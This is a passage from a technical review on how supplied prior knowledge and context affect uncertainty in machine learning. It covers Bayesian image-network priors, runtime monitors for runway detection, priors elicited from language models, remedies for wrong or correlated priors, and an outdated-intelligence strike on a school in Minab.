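Izmailov and colleagues explain the mechanism with handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. These pixels have the value zero, so the weights attached to them don't affect the training predictions. The data therefore provide no information about these weights, and their posterior equals their prior. Each sampled network has random weights there, which make its predictions worse only when noise or fog brightens the corners. Conventional training includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes the unused ones to zero, so the corners don't affect the network's predictions.

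Suppose 300 pixels are always black in training, and their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1. If a fault raises each of these pixels to 0.5, the input to a unit in the first layer shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √300, or about 0.87. If the weights were zero, the input would not shift. Averaging many sampled networks does not cancel the effect, because the units respond differently to positive and negative shifts.

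The same thing happens with any linear relation that holds throughout the training data, such as two neighbouring pixels that always have equal values. Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed a prior for the first layer that follows the variation in the training images:

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\,\Sigma + \varepsilon I) .$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. In directions where the training images never vary, the prior variance is $\varepsilon$. If this variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.01, the shift in the example falls from 0.87 to 0.087.

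This prior made Bayesian networks more accurate on most kinds of corrupted image, and often competitive with an ensemble of ten conventional networks. But the Bayesian network still did worse than a single conventional one on photographs with altered contrast, and the new prior alone brought little improvement for one type of network trained on digits. Accurate sampling also took so much computation that the experiments were limited to small networks and datasets.

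D'Angelo and Henning mention this work in passing as an example of priors that encode how to predict beyond the training data, which they treat as a separate problem from detecting unfamiliar inputs. The two aims can conflict. When the corner pixels change, random weights on them spoil the prediction, but they also make the sampled networks' predictions differ, which could serve as a warning. A prior that stops the corners from affecting the output removes both effects. That is desirable if the change is dirt on the lens, but not if it is an object entering the picture.

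### A cow on a beach

The boat example kept the image and the context separate, but a network's internal features usually mix an object with its background. In *Context is All You Need* (April 2026), Delanois, Joshi and colleagues tried to correct such features directly. They gave VGG19, a standard image classifier, a photograph of a cow on a beach. Most cows in the classifier's training data stood in fields or on farms, and it confidently labelled this one a French bulldog.

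Delanois and colleagues collected six to eight web images each of farms, beaches and cities. For each scene, they averaged the features from one layer of the network to get a context vector $c$. They then changed the cow picture's features $h$ at that layer:

$$\tilde h = h + \sum_j \alpha_j\,(c_j - h) .$$

A positive $\alpha_j$ adds a scene and a negative one removes it. The network's weights stay the same.

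| Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|
| None | "French bulldog", with high confidence |
| Some farm added | "Ox", which is correct, but only in a narrow range and with low confidence |
| Too much farm added | "Barn" |
| Farm added and beach removed | "Ox" over a wider range and with higher confidence |
| City added, with or without removing the beach | Never "ox" |

The formula explains the barn result. With one scene, it equals $(1-\alpha)h + \alpha c$, so at $\alpha = 0.3$ the features are 70% cow picture and 30% average farm, and at $\alpha = 1$ they contain nothing from the cow picture. The range of $\alpha$ that gave the correct answer was narrow in this example, and the best value varies from image to image, so a system would need a way to choose $\alpha$ without knowing the answer.

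The context that corrected the label was also false, since the cow was not on a farm. The method makes an unfamiliar picture more like the scenes in the network's training data, rather than giving the network a true statement about its surroundings. A true statement that the picture shows a beach is still useful, because it identifies which scene to remove.

Delanois and colleagues also tested the method on wildlife photographs from several camera locations and on PACS, the collection of pictures in several styles. They trained each classifier on one location or style and tested it on all of them. Only adding the training scene helped little in small amounts and did harm in large ones. Only removing the new scene gave modest but fairly safe gains. Doing both raised accuracy in unfamiliar settings by 8–10% on average, with no loss in the familiar one. These figures are for the strengths that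 scored best on test images, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

The experiment assumes that someone has already identified the new setting and supplied a few images from it, so it shows how context can correct a prediction after a system has recognised an unfamiliar scene, not how to recognise one. Delanois and colleagues measured accuracy and, for the cow, the network's confidence, but not calibration.

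### Stated operating conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written list of the conditions in which designers intend a system to work. It can cover weather, lighting, location, time of day and speed. A monitor rejects the network's output if current conditions fall outside the list. The monitor uses simple rules, so engineers can verify it more easily than a neural network.

A list of permitted environments describes the surroundings in a scene better than its contents. For example, a list that includes harbours does not rule out a seaplane in one. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) adds that a written operational design domain (ODD) is generally incomplete and may refer to conditions that the system cannot observe.

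*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measures how many failures an operational design domain (ODD) check catches in a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone, up to 3 nautical miles from the runway. The data included no weather information, so the monitor could check only the cone, using the aircraft's position and orientation.

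They compared it with two other checks. One measured four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training images. It followed a method used in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). The other examined values inside the network and rejected those outside the range typical of correct detections.

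The test set had 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were absent from training. The network made an error on 20.2% of them. These percentages follow from the published results:

| Check | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD (approach cone) | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
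| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| ODD and internal values | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The ODD check alone was barely better than chance. It rejected 20.5% of all images and caught 23% of the errors, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught 20.5%. The approach cone marks where the designers expected the aircraft to be, but the network evidently fails almost as often inside it as outside. Together, the three checks caught almost half the errors, but the error rate among the accepted images was still nearly as high as among all images. Dario and colleagues say that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

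Checks from outside the network were more useful when the images were clearly abnormal. Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the test images at three strengths. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The image-property check rejected every one of them, while the check on internal values caught only 6% of the errors. Noise disturbs the internal values too, so a monitor that relies on them can fail when the network does.

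In the heaviest fog, the network's error rate rose to 29%. The approach-cone check could not detect the fog because the aircraft's position was unchanged. The image-property check caught 96% of the errors, but it also rejected 94% of the correct results. A reliable fog report would have let the ODD monitor reject all these images, including the 71% that the network handled correctly. Rejecting them all might be acceptable in an aircraft with a pilot ready to take over, but much less so in one without.

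Engineers can also use an ODD to adjust confidence gradually, instead of only classifying conditions as inside or outside it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a prototype for a car that parks itself. A Bayesian network combines rain, fog, lighting and speed with the object detector's own uncertainty and with how well the detector's training data cover the relevant situations. For example, if a detector were right 98% of the time in clear weather and 70% in dense fog, and fog reports were correct 90% of the time, confidence should fall to 73% after a fog report. The prototype's initial probabilities come largely from experts' judgement, so engineers would have to compare the resulting confidence with the detector's actual error rate in each condition.

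## When the supplied knowledge is wrong

A wrong prior can still improve an estimate if its error is small compared with its stated width. But the formula for the reported variance does not include the prior's error, so a system can become more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. Several methods limit the damage by comparing the prior with data, assuming that sources share errors, or using several priors. The methods that rely on data work worst when data are scarce, which is also when a wrong prior does the most harm.

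### How wrong a prior can be and still help

Suppose a system estimates a fixed quantity $\theta$, such as the average delay on a route, from $n$ independent measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Without a prior, it uses their average $\bar y$, which has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. With a normal prior centred on $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, it uses a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta = w\,m + (1-w)\,\bar y, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\tau^2} .$$

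Let $\delta = m - \theta$ be the prior's error. The prior shifts the estimate by $w\delta$ and shrinks the effect of measurement noise by a factor of $1-w$, so the mean squared error is

$$w^2\delta^2 + (1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{\sigma^4\delta^2 + n\sigma^2\tau^4}{(\sigma^2+n\tau^2)^2} .$$

The prior helps if this is no larger than $\sigma^2/n$. Multiplying both sides by $n(\sigma^2+n\tau^2)^2$, cancelling the term they share and dividing by $\sigma^4$ leaves

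$$n\,(\delta^2 - 2\tau^2) \le \sigma^2 .$$

If the prior's error $\delta$ is at most 1.41 times its standard deviation $\tau$, the prior helps for any number of measurements. If the error is larger, the prior helps only up to $n = \sigma^2/(\delta^2-2\tau^2)$ measurements, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. Zou and Liu (2026) prove this condition in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, as one of several classical results they use to interpret their experiments.

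With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the mean squared errors are:

| Measurements | No prior | Prior exactly right | Prior off by 0.7 | Prior off by 0.8 | Prior off by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.040 | 0.354 | 0.450 | 1.480 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.058 | 0.123 | 0.142 | 0.355 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.306 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.235 |

A prior that is off by 0.7 helps at every sample size, and one that is off by 0.8 helps up to seven measurements. A prior that is off by 1.5 increases the error from the first measurement. The increase shrinks as data accumulate. After 100 measurements, the worst of these priors raises the error only from 0.0100 to 0.0126.

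Nobody can apply this condition directly, because anyone who knew $\delta$ would correct the prior. But it explains why the same knowledge can help when a new city has ten recorded drives and do slight harm once it has a thousand.

### Why the reported variance stays small

The system reports the variance

$$v = \frac{\sigma^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + n\tau^2} ,$$

which, as in a Kalman filter, is the same whether the prior is right or badly wrong.

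The reported variance equals the actual mean squared error when $\delta^2 = \tau^2$. When the prior's error $\delta$ is between $\tau$ and $1.41\,\tau$, the prior improves the estimate at every sample size but makes the system overconfident. For example, with ten measurements and a prior that is off by 0.7, the mean squared error falls from 0.100 to 0.091, but the system reports a variance of 0.071. A test that measured only accuracy would show the improvement without revealing the overconfidence.

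A prior that is off by 1.5 does much more damage. After ten measurements, it shifts the estimate by 0.43 on average, while a 95% interval extends only 0.52 to either side. Measurement noise moves the estimate with a standard deviation of 0.23, so the interval contains the truth about 66% of the time. It contains the truth 5% of the time after a single measurement and 91% after a hundred. Intervals computed without a prior would be wider but would contain the truth 95% of the time at every sample size.

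### Priors written by language models

Zou and Liu tested language models as a source of prior knowledge that is easy to obtain but often wrong. A regression predicts an outcome, such as the price of a house, from features such as its floor area, and each feature has a coefficient that measures how strongly it affects the prediction. They gave the models the names and descriptions of the features, without the data, and asked for a best guess and a standard deviation for each coefficient. They then used these estimates as the prior for a regression on a small sample.

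They used Claude Opus 4.7 on five sets of data and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, on all six and in most of the further tests. The comparison was demanding. Each language-model prior had to beat the best of several standard priors centred on zero, most of which use the data to decide how strongly to pull the coefficients towards zero. These are the root-mean-square errors for four of the data sets with 20 training cases, averaged over 100 random splits:

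| Data | Best prior centred on zero | Language-model prior |
|---|---|---|
| California house prices, partly artificial | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| New York house prices, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 |
| California house prices, real | 1.726 | 2.162 |

The New York data are the strongest evidence that the priors can help. They cover 1,434 sales from May and June 2026, after the training cut-off of the Gemini model that wrote the prior, so the model could not have memorised them. The gain was 5.8% with 20 cases, 3.4% with 35 and 2.2% with 50, and it disappeared by 100. On the real California data, the language-model prior did 25% worse, but a few extreme test cases caused the difference. Among test cases within the range of the training data, it was the best prior. So whether a prior appears to help can depend on how it is scored as well as on the data.

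Zou and Liu then fixed a rule for selecting further data sets before retrieving any, so they could not pick favourable ones. The rule selected 18 outside problems, and the Gemini model supplied the prior for each. With 20 training cases, the prior improved results on six problems by 1.7% to 7.4%. On eight others, results ranged from 1.2% better to 3.7% worse. On the remaining four, the prior raised the error by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four used artificial data, and the written descriptions given to the model did not match how the data had been generated.

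### Hidden names and shuffled descriptions

Zou and Liu tested whether a language model helps merely by supplying cautious numbers that would suit any regression. They replaced the feature names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, and removed the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 then returned a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one for every coefficient, each time they asked. The Gemini model returned means at or near zero on all 28 problems tested. The useful information must therefore have come from the names and descriptions, though this test doesn't show whether the models understood them or recalled published results.

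They also deliberately supplied false context. On the New York data, they gave the columns neutral names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. The model's priors followed the false descriptions in all 20 shuffles of the main test, and such a prior gave an error 10% higher than a standard prior with mean zero and variance one. When they kept the real names and shuffled only the descriptions, the prior hardly changed on 17 of the 28 problems, because the model relied on the names. In a data set with columns named X1 to X8, the model could not rely on the names, and the worst prior based on false descriptions raised the error by 53%.

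Three further problems came from formulas, such as the one for the drop in pressure along a pipe. The prompt described the setting but not the formula. The model gave every relevant coefficient the right sign and every irrelevant one a mean of exactly zero, but it got the sizes wrong. With 20 cases, the priors did better than one of the stronger standard methods on two problems and matched it on the third.

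The stated standard deviations were much less useful as measures of uncertainty. The 95% intervals they imply contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients. Zou and Liu also cite Hobor and colleagues, who asked eleven language models for 95% intervals and found that the intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. Zou and Liu advise against treating the model's stated figure as a measure of uncertainty at all.

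### Sources that share an error

An obvious remedy is to ask many times and combine the answers. If $K$ sources have independent errors with variance $s^2$, their average has a variance of $s^2/K$. But if each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right) ,$$

which never falls below $\rho s^2$.

Zou and Liu found that errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts, and models from different companies. Suppose the correlation is 0.95 and a system averages 20 answers, each with error variance $s^2$. The variance of the average's error is about $0.95\,s^2$, but a system that assumes independence reports $0.05\,s^2$, which is 19 times too small. Its 95% intervals then contain the truth only 35% of the time. The 20 answers carry about as much information as 1.05 independent ones. In Zou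 and Liu's test, the average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than one answer.

Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to report a feature's overall association with price. Larger houses tend to have more bathrooms, so price rises with the number of bathrooms even if an extra bathroom adds little value itself. A regression that already includes floor area needs the smaller effect, with area held fixed. On the California data, reporting the overall association instead accounted for 97% of the squared error in the priors. Removing this part of the error lowered the correlation between different models' errors from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78, but neither rewording the prompt nor applying a mathematical correction repaired the priors.

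Zou and Liu prove that adding sources makes pooling worse if they all share a fixed error. The pool settles on the wrong value, its reported variance keeps shrinking, and the chance that its intervals contain the truth falls towards zero. The same calculation applies to a tracker that counts thousands of laser points matched to one faulty map, or to several analysts who consulted the same database.

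A safer rule is to average the stated variances and add the spread among the answers. The reported variance then never falls below the average stated variance, though the central estimate is still just as wrong. Another option is to treat each model as having its own unknown bias, which stops repeated questions to one model from shrinking the uncertainty indefinitely. This can't correct a bias that all the models share, because such a bias can't be detected from their answers. Zou and Liu did not measure how strongly the errors of different frontier models correlate, so stronger models might be more independent than these.

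### Letting the data set the prior's width

Since the centre of a language model's prior was more useful than its width, one remedy is to keep the centre and estimate the width from the data. Suppose there are $p$ coefficients, and the data alone give independent estimates $z$, each with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The best-fitting width is

$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\lVert z - m\rVert^2}{p} - \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right) .$$

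The first part is the average squared gap between the data and the prior. Subtracting the amount that noise would cause leaves an estimate of the prior's own squared error. In the earlier example, with ten measurements and a gap of 1.5, the prior's variance rises from 0.25 to 2.15, so the prior's share of the estimate falls from 29% to 4%.

With at least five coefficients and estimates of this simple kind, the method has a lower expected total squared error than using no prior, whatever the true coefficients are. It has no such guarantee against a moderate prior centred on zero. In a stress test with randomly drawn coefficients, which no model could guess, the language-model prior with its stated width scored 0.095 nats worse than the standard prior with variance one. Choosing the width from the data cut this loss to 0.023 nats. On an air-quality problem, it cut the increase in error from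 17.5% to 4.3%. On three data sets where the language-model prior was good, however, the stated width did 0.5% to 2.5% better.

The method can fail badly with very few data. With a single measurement and a prior that is off by 1.5, the measurement has a 30% chance of falling within 1 of the prior's centre. The formula then sets the width to zero, and the system reports a value that is off by 1.5 with no uncertainty. Averaging over more coefficients makes this less likely, but the method still treats an uncertain width as exact.

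That may be why the remedy improved accuracy at the expense of calibration. With 20 training cases, Zou and Liu checked how often 90% intervals contained the true coefficients:

| Prior | Coverage of 90% intervals, by data set |
|---|---|
| Nearly flat, or standard prior with variance one | 89–94% |
| Language-model prior, stated width | 60–81% |
| Language-model prior, width set by the data | 33–71% |

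Interval coverage for predicted outcomes varied much less, with averages from 82.5% to 88.9% across all methods, because most of the uncertainty in a single prediction comes from noise. A team that checked only its predictions could therefore miss serious overconfidence about the coefficients.

### Mixing the prior with a vague one

A robust mixture allows in advance for the possibility that the knowledge is wrong. It gives most of the probability to the informed prior and the rest to a much wider one:

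$$p(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{N}(m,\tau^2) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{N}(m,\tau_v^2) .$$

Each part of the prior then gains or loses weight depending on how well it predicted the data, much as a tracking filter updates the probabilities of its motion models. If the data fall far from the informed part, the vague part gets most of the weight and the reported variance grows.

Suppose the informed prior starts with a weight of 80%, the vague prior has a standard deviation of 2, and the measurements average 1.5 away from the centre that both priors share. After one measurement, the informed prior's weight is still 80%, because a single noisy reading is almost equally likely under either prior. The weight falls to 42% after ten measurements and to 22% after a hundred.

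A vaguer fallback prior offers less protection. If its standard deviation were 5 instead of 2, the informed prior would keep 59% of the weight after ten measurements. The fallback would spread its probability over so many values that it would give little to any of them, including the correct one.

In Zou and Liu's tests, the mixture was the most dependable remedy. Its error was at most 7.5% above that of the best choice in hindsight across 40 combinations of outside problem and sample size. It kept 88% of the language-model prior's gain on the diabetes data and 92% on the New York data. In the stress test, it halved the harm that remained after the data had set the width. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show that its intervals were well calibrated.

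### Testing for a conflict

A system can also check the prior before using it. If the prior and the noise level are right, the quantity

$$\frac{(\bar y - m)^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

exceeds 3.84. For a prior that is off by 1.5, the test raises an alarm 86% of the time after ten measurements but only 24% after one. After one measurement, a system that trusts the prior has intervals that contain the truth just 5% of the time. The test is therefore weakest where the damage is greatest, as in the car park, where a poor satellite signal hid the map's error.

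The next table compares the remedies so far for the prior that is off by 1.5. It assumes that the measurements happen to average exactly the true value, so any error comes from the prior:

| Method | Error after 1 measurement | Reported standard deviation | Error after 10 measurements | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior with fixed width | 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Width set by the data | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
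| Robust mixture | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Prior dropped if the test raises an alarm | 1.20 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.32 |
| No prior | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.32 |

All three remedies work reasonably well with ten measurements. With one measurement, the test has no effect and the mixture helps only a little. Setting the width from the data looks best in this case, but a different measurement could have produced the zero width described above.

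Zou and Liu tried their own conflict test, which they call a gate. It accepted the language model's prior unless zero was closer to a rough estimate from the data. On every split, the gate rejected the priors for the two artificial data sets with misleading descriptions but accepted the air-quality prior. The true air-quality coefficients were large, so even a poor prior was closer to them than zero was. The gate's error was up to 13.9% above the best choice in hindsight, nearly twice the mixture's worst figure.

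An alarm from such a test doesn't show whether the prior or the data are at fault, and a system that drops the prior after every alarm loses its protection against a broken sensor. The test also can't detect an error that the prior and the data share. Zou and Liu give the example of social bias: if historical prices reflect discrimination and the language model learned the same pattern, the prior will agree with the data and pass the test.

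### Covariance intersection

In sensor fusion, the usual worry is that two estimates share an error of unknown size, for instance because two trackers use the same map. Covariance intersection combines estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$, with covariances $P_1$ and $P_2$, without any assumption about how their errors correlate:

$$P^{-1} = \omega P_1^{-1} + (1-\omega)P_2^{-1}, \qquad x = P\,\bigl[\omega P_1^{-1}x_1 + (1-\omega)P_2^{-1}x_2\bigr] .$$

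The weight $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1, and engineers usually choose it to make $P$ as small as possible. The weights on the two inverse covariances add up to one, whereas the ordinary formula for independent errors adds both in full and so counts shared information twice.

If two trackers each report a variance of 4 for the same position, the ordinary formula, which assumes independent errors, gives a combined variance of 2, while covariance intersection gives 4. The second figure is right if the errors are identical and twice as large as it should be if they are independent. Covariance intersection reduces the variance more when the trackers have different strengths. Suppose one has a variance of 1 along the road and 9 across it, and the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection then gives 1.8 in both directions, compared with 0.9 under independence.

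Covariance intersection guarantees a result that is not overconfident, whatever the correlation between its inputs, but only if neither input is overconfident. A wrong map breaks that condition. For the vehicle in the car park, the method would discard the correct satellite fix and report the road's position, because the road has the smaller stated variance. It therefore protects against counting the same evidence twice, but not against a single wrong source with a small stated variance. It also doesn't learn from data, so more measurements don't reveal the error unless someone adds a test for conflict between the inputs.

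### Sets of priors

All these remedies start from one prior, even if it has two parts. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single distribution can't fully express ignorance. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard pack is 1 in 52 if the pack is complete. If a pack of 52 cards might lack the ace or hold two of them, the answer should be a range from 0 to 1 in 26. A Bayesian who averages over these possibilities may report 1 in 52 again, which would look the same as an answer based on a careful count of the cards.

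A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the available knowledge does not rule out. The system updates each one with the data and reports the range of answers. In the running example, suppose the engineer allows the prior's centre to lie anywhere within 1.5 of the stated value. After ten measurements, the combined 95% interval extends 0.95 to either side, and it contains the true value about 99% of the time even if the prior is off by 1.5. The single prior's interval contained it 66% of the time.

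But an interval based on the ten measurements alone would extend only 0.62, so a set this cautious is worse than no prior. This effect is related to the dilation that Grünwald described. After ten measurements, the set gives a narrower interval than the data alone only if the engineer can place the centre to within 0.34. After one measurement, placing it to within 1.35 is enough. Sets of priors are therefore most useful when data are scarce, which is also when the other remedies are weakest. But someone has to know roughly how wrong the supplied knowledge could be. If the true value lies outside what the set allows for, the set fails as a single wrong prior does.

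Manchingal and colleagues also report experiments on a standard collection of small photographs. Networks that output ranges or sets of probabilities detected unfamiliar images better than Bayesian networks and ensembles did, and balanced accuracy and calibration better. These experiments did not involve wrong priors, and Manchingal and colleagues advocate the approach. They acknowledge that priors over priors, as in a hierarchical Bayesian model, could address some of the same problems but would take a lot of computation. A system that has to act must also turn its range or set of probabilities into a decision. A common method takes the centre, and a user who sees only that number cannot tell how wide the range was.

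### Outdated records in intelligence and targeting

Knowledge that was correct when recorded can also become wrong over time. *Context Assumptions for Threat Assessment Systems*, a chapter in a book on information fusion that Snidaro co-edited, links intelligence errors and failures to misrepresented context and traces them to unstated assumptions made by designers and users of decision-support systems.

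A missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, appears to be a grave example. It happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign, and Iranian officials say it killed more than 175 children and teachers (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. American forces had been attacking an adjacent base that once included the school building. People briefed on the investigation said that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. CNN reported the same, citing two sources.

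*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report by Cohen, describes warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed these warnings in a rush to provide targets. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) refers to public reports that an analyst had questioned the assessment of the building as early as 2019. If these accounts are right, better uncertainty estimates alone would not have prevented the strike, because people had recorded doubts and others overrode them.

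These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, and it is still unclear why the old data stayed in use or who failed to check them. In July, a Pentagon official said that the investigation was still under way. President Trump has said that old intelligence may have played a part and that he doubts any report can be conclusive. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections.

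There is also no evidence that an AI system caused the mistake. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, an AI program that combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets in the campaign. But sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for this strike. The case is therefore evidence of the danger of outdated records, but does not test how an AI system expresses uncertainty.

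Passing doubtful cases to a person is a common safeguard, but it works only if that person can check them. At a congressional hearing in September, the researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that the person who makes the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a system's recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

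Software can at least lower the confidence assigned to a record as it ages. If 3% of buildings change their use each year, a record that was correct ten years ago has a 74% chance of still being correct. A database that stores the date of the last check can calculate this figure and lower it every year, just as a tracking filter adds process noise between measurements. The 3% is an average over many buildings, however, so someone still has to look at a site again to find out whether it has become a school.
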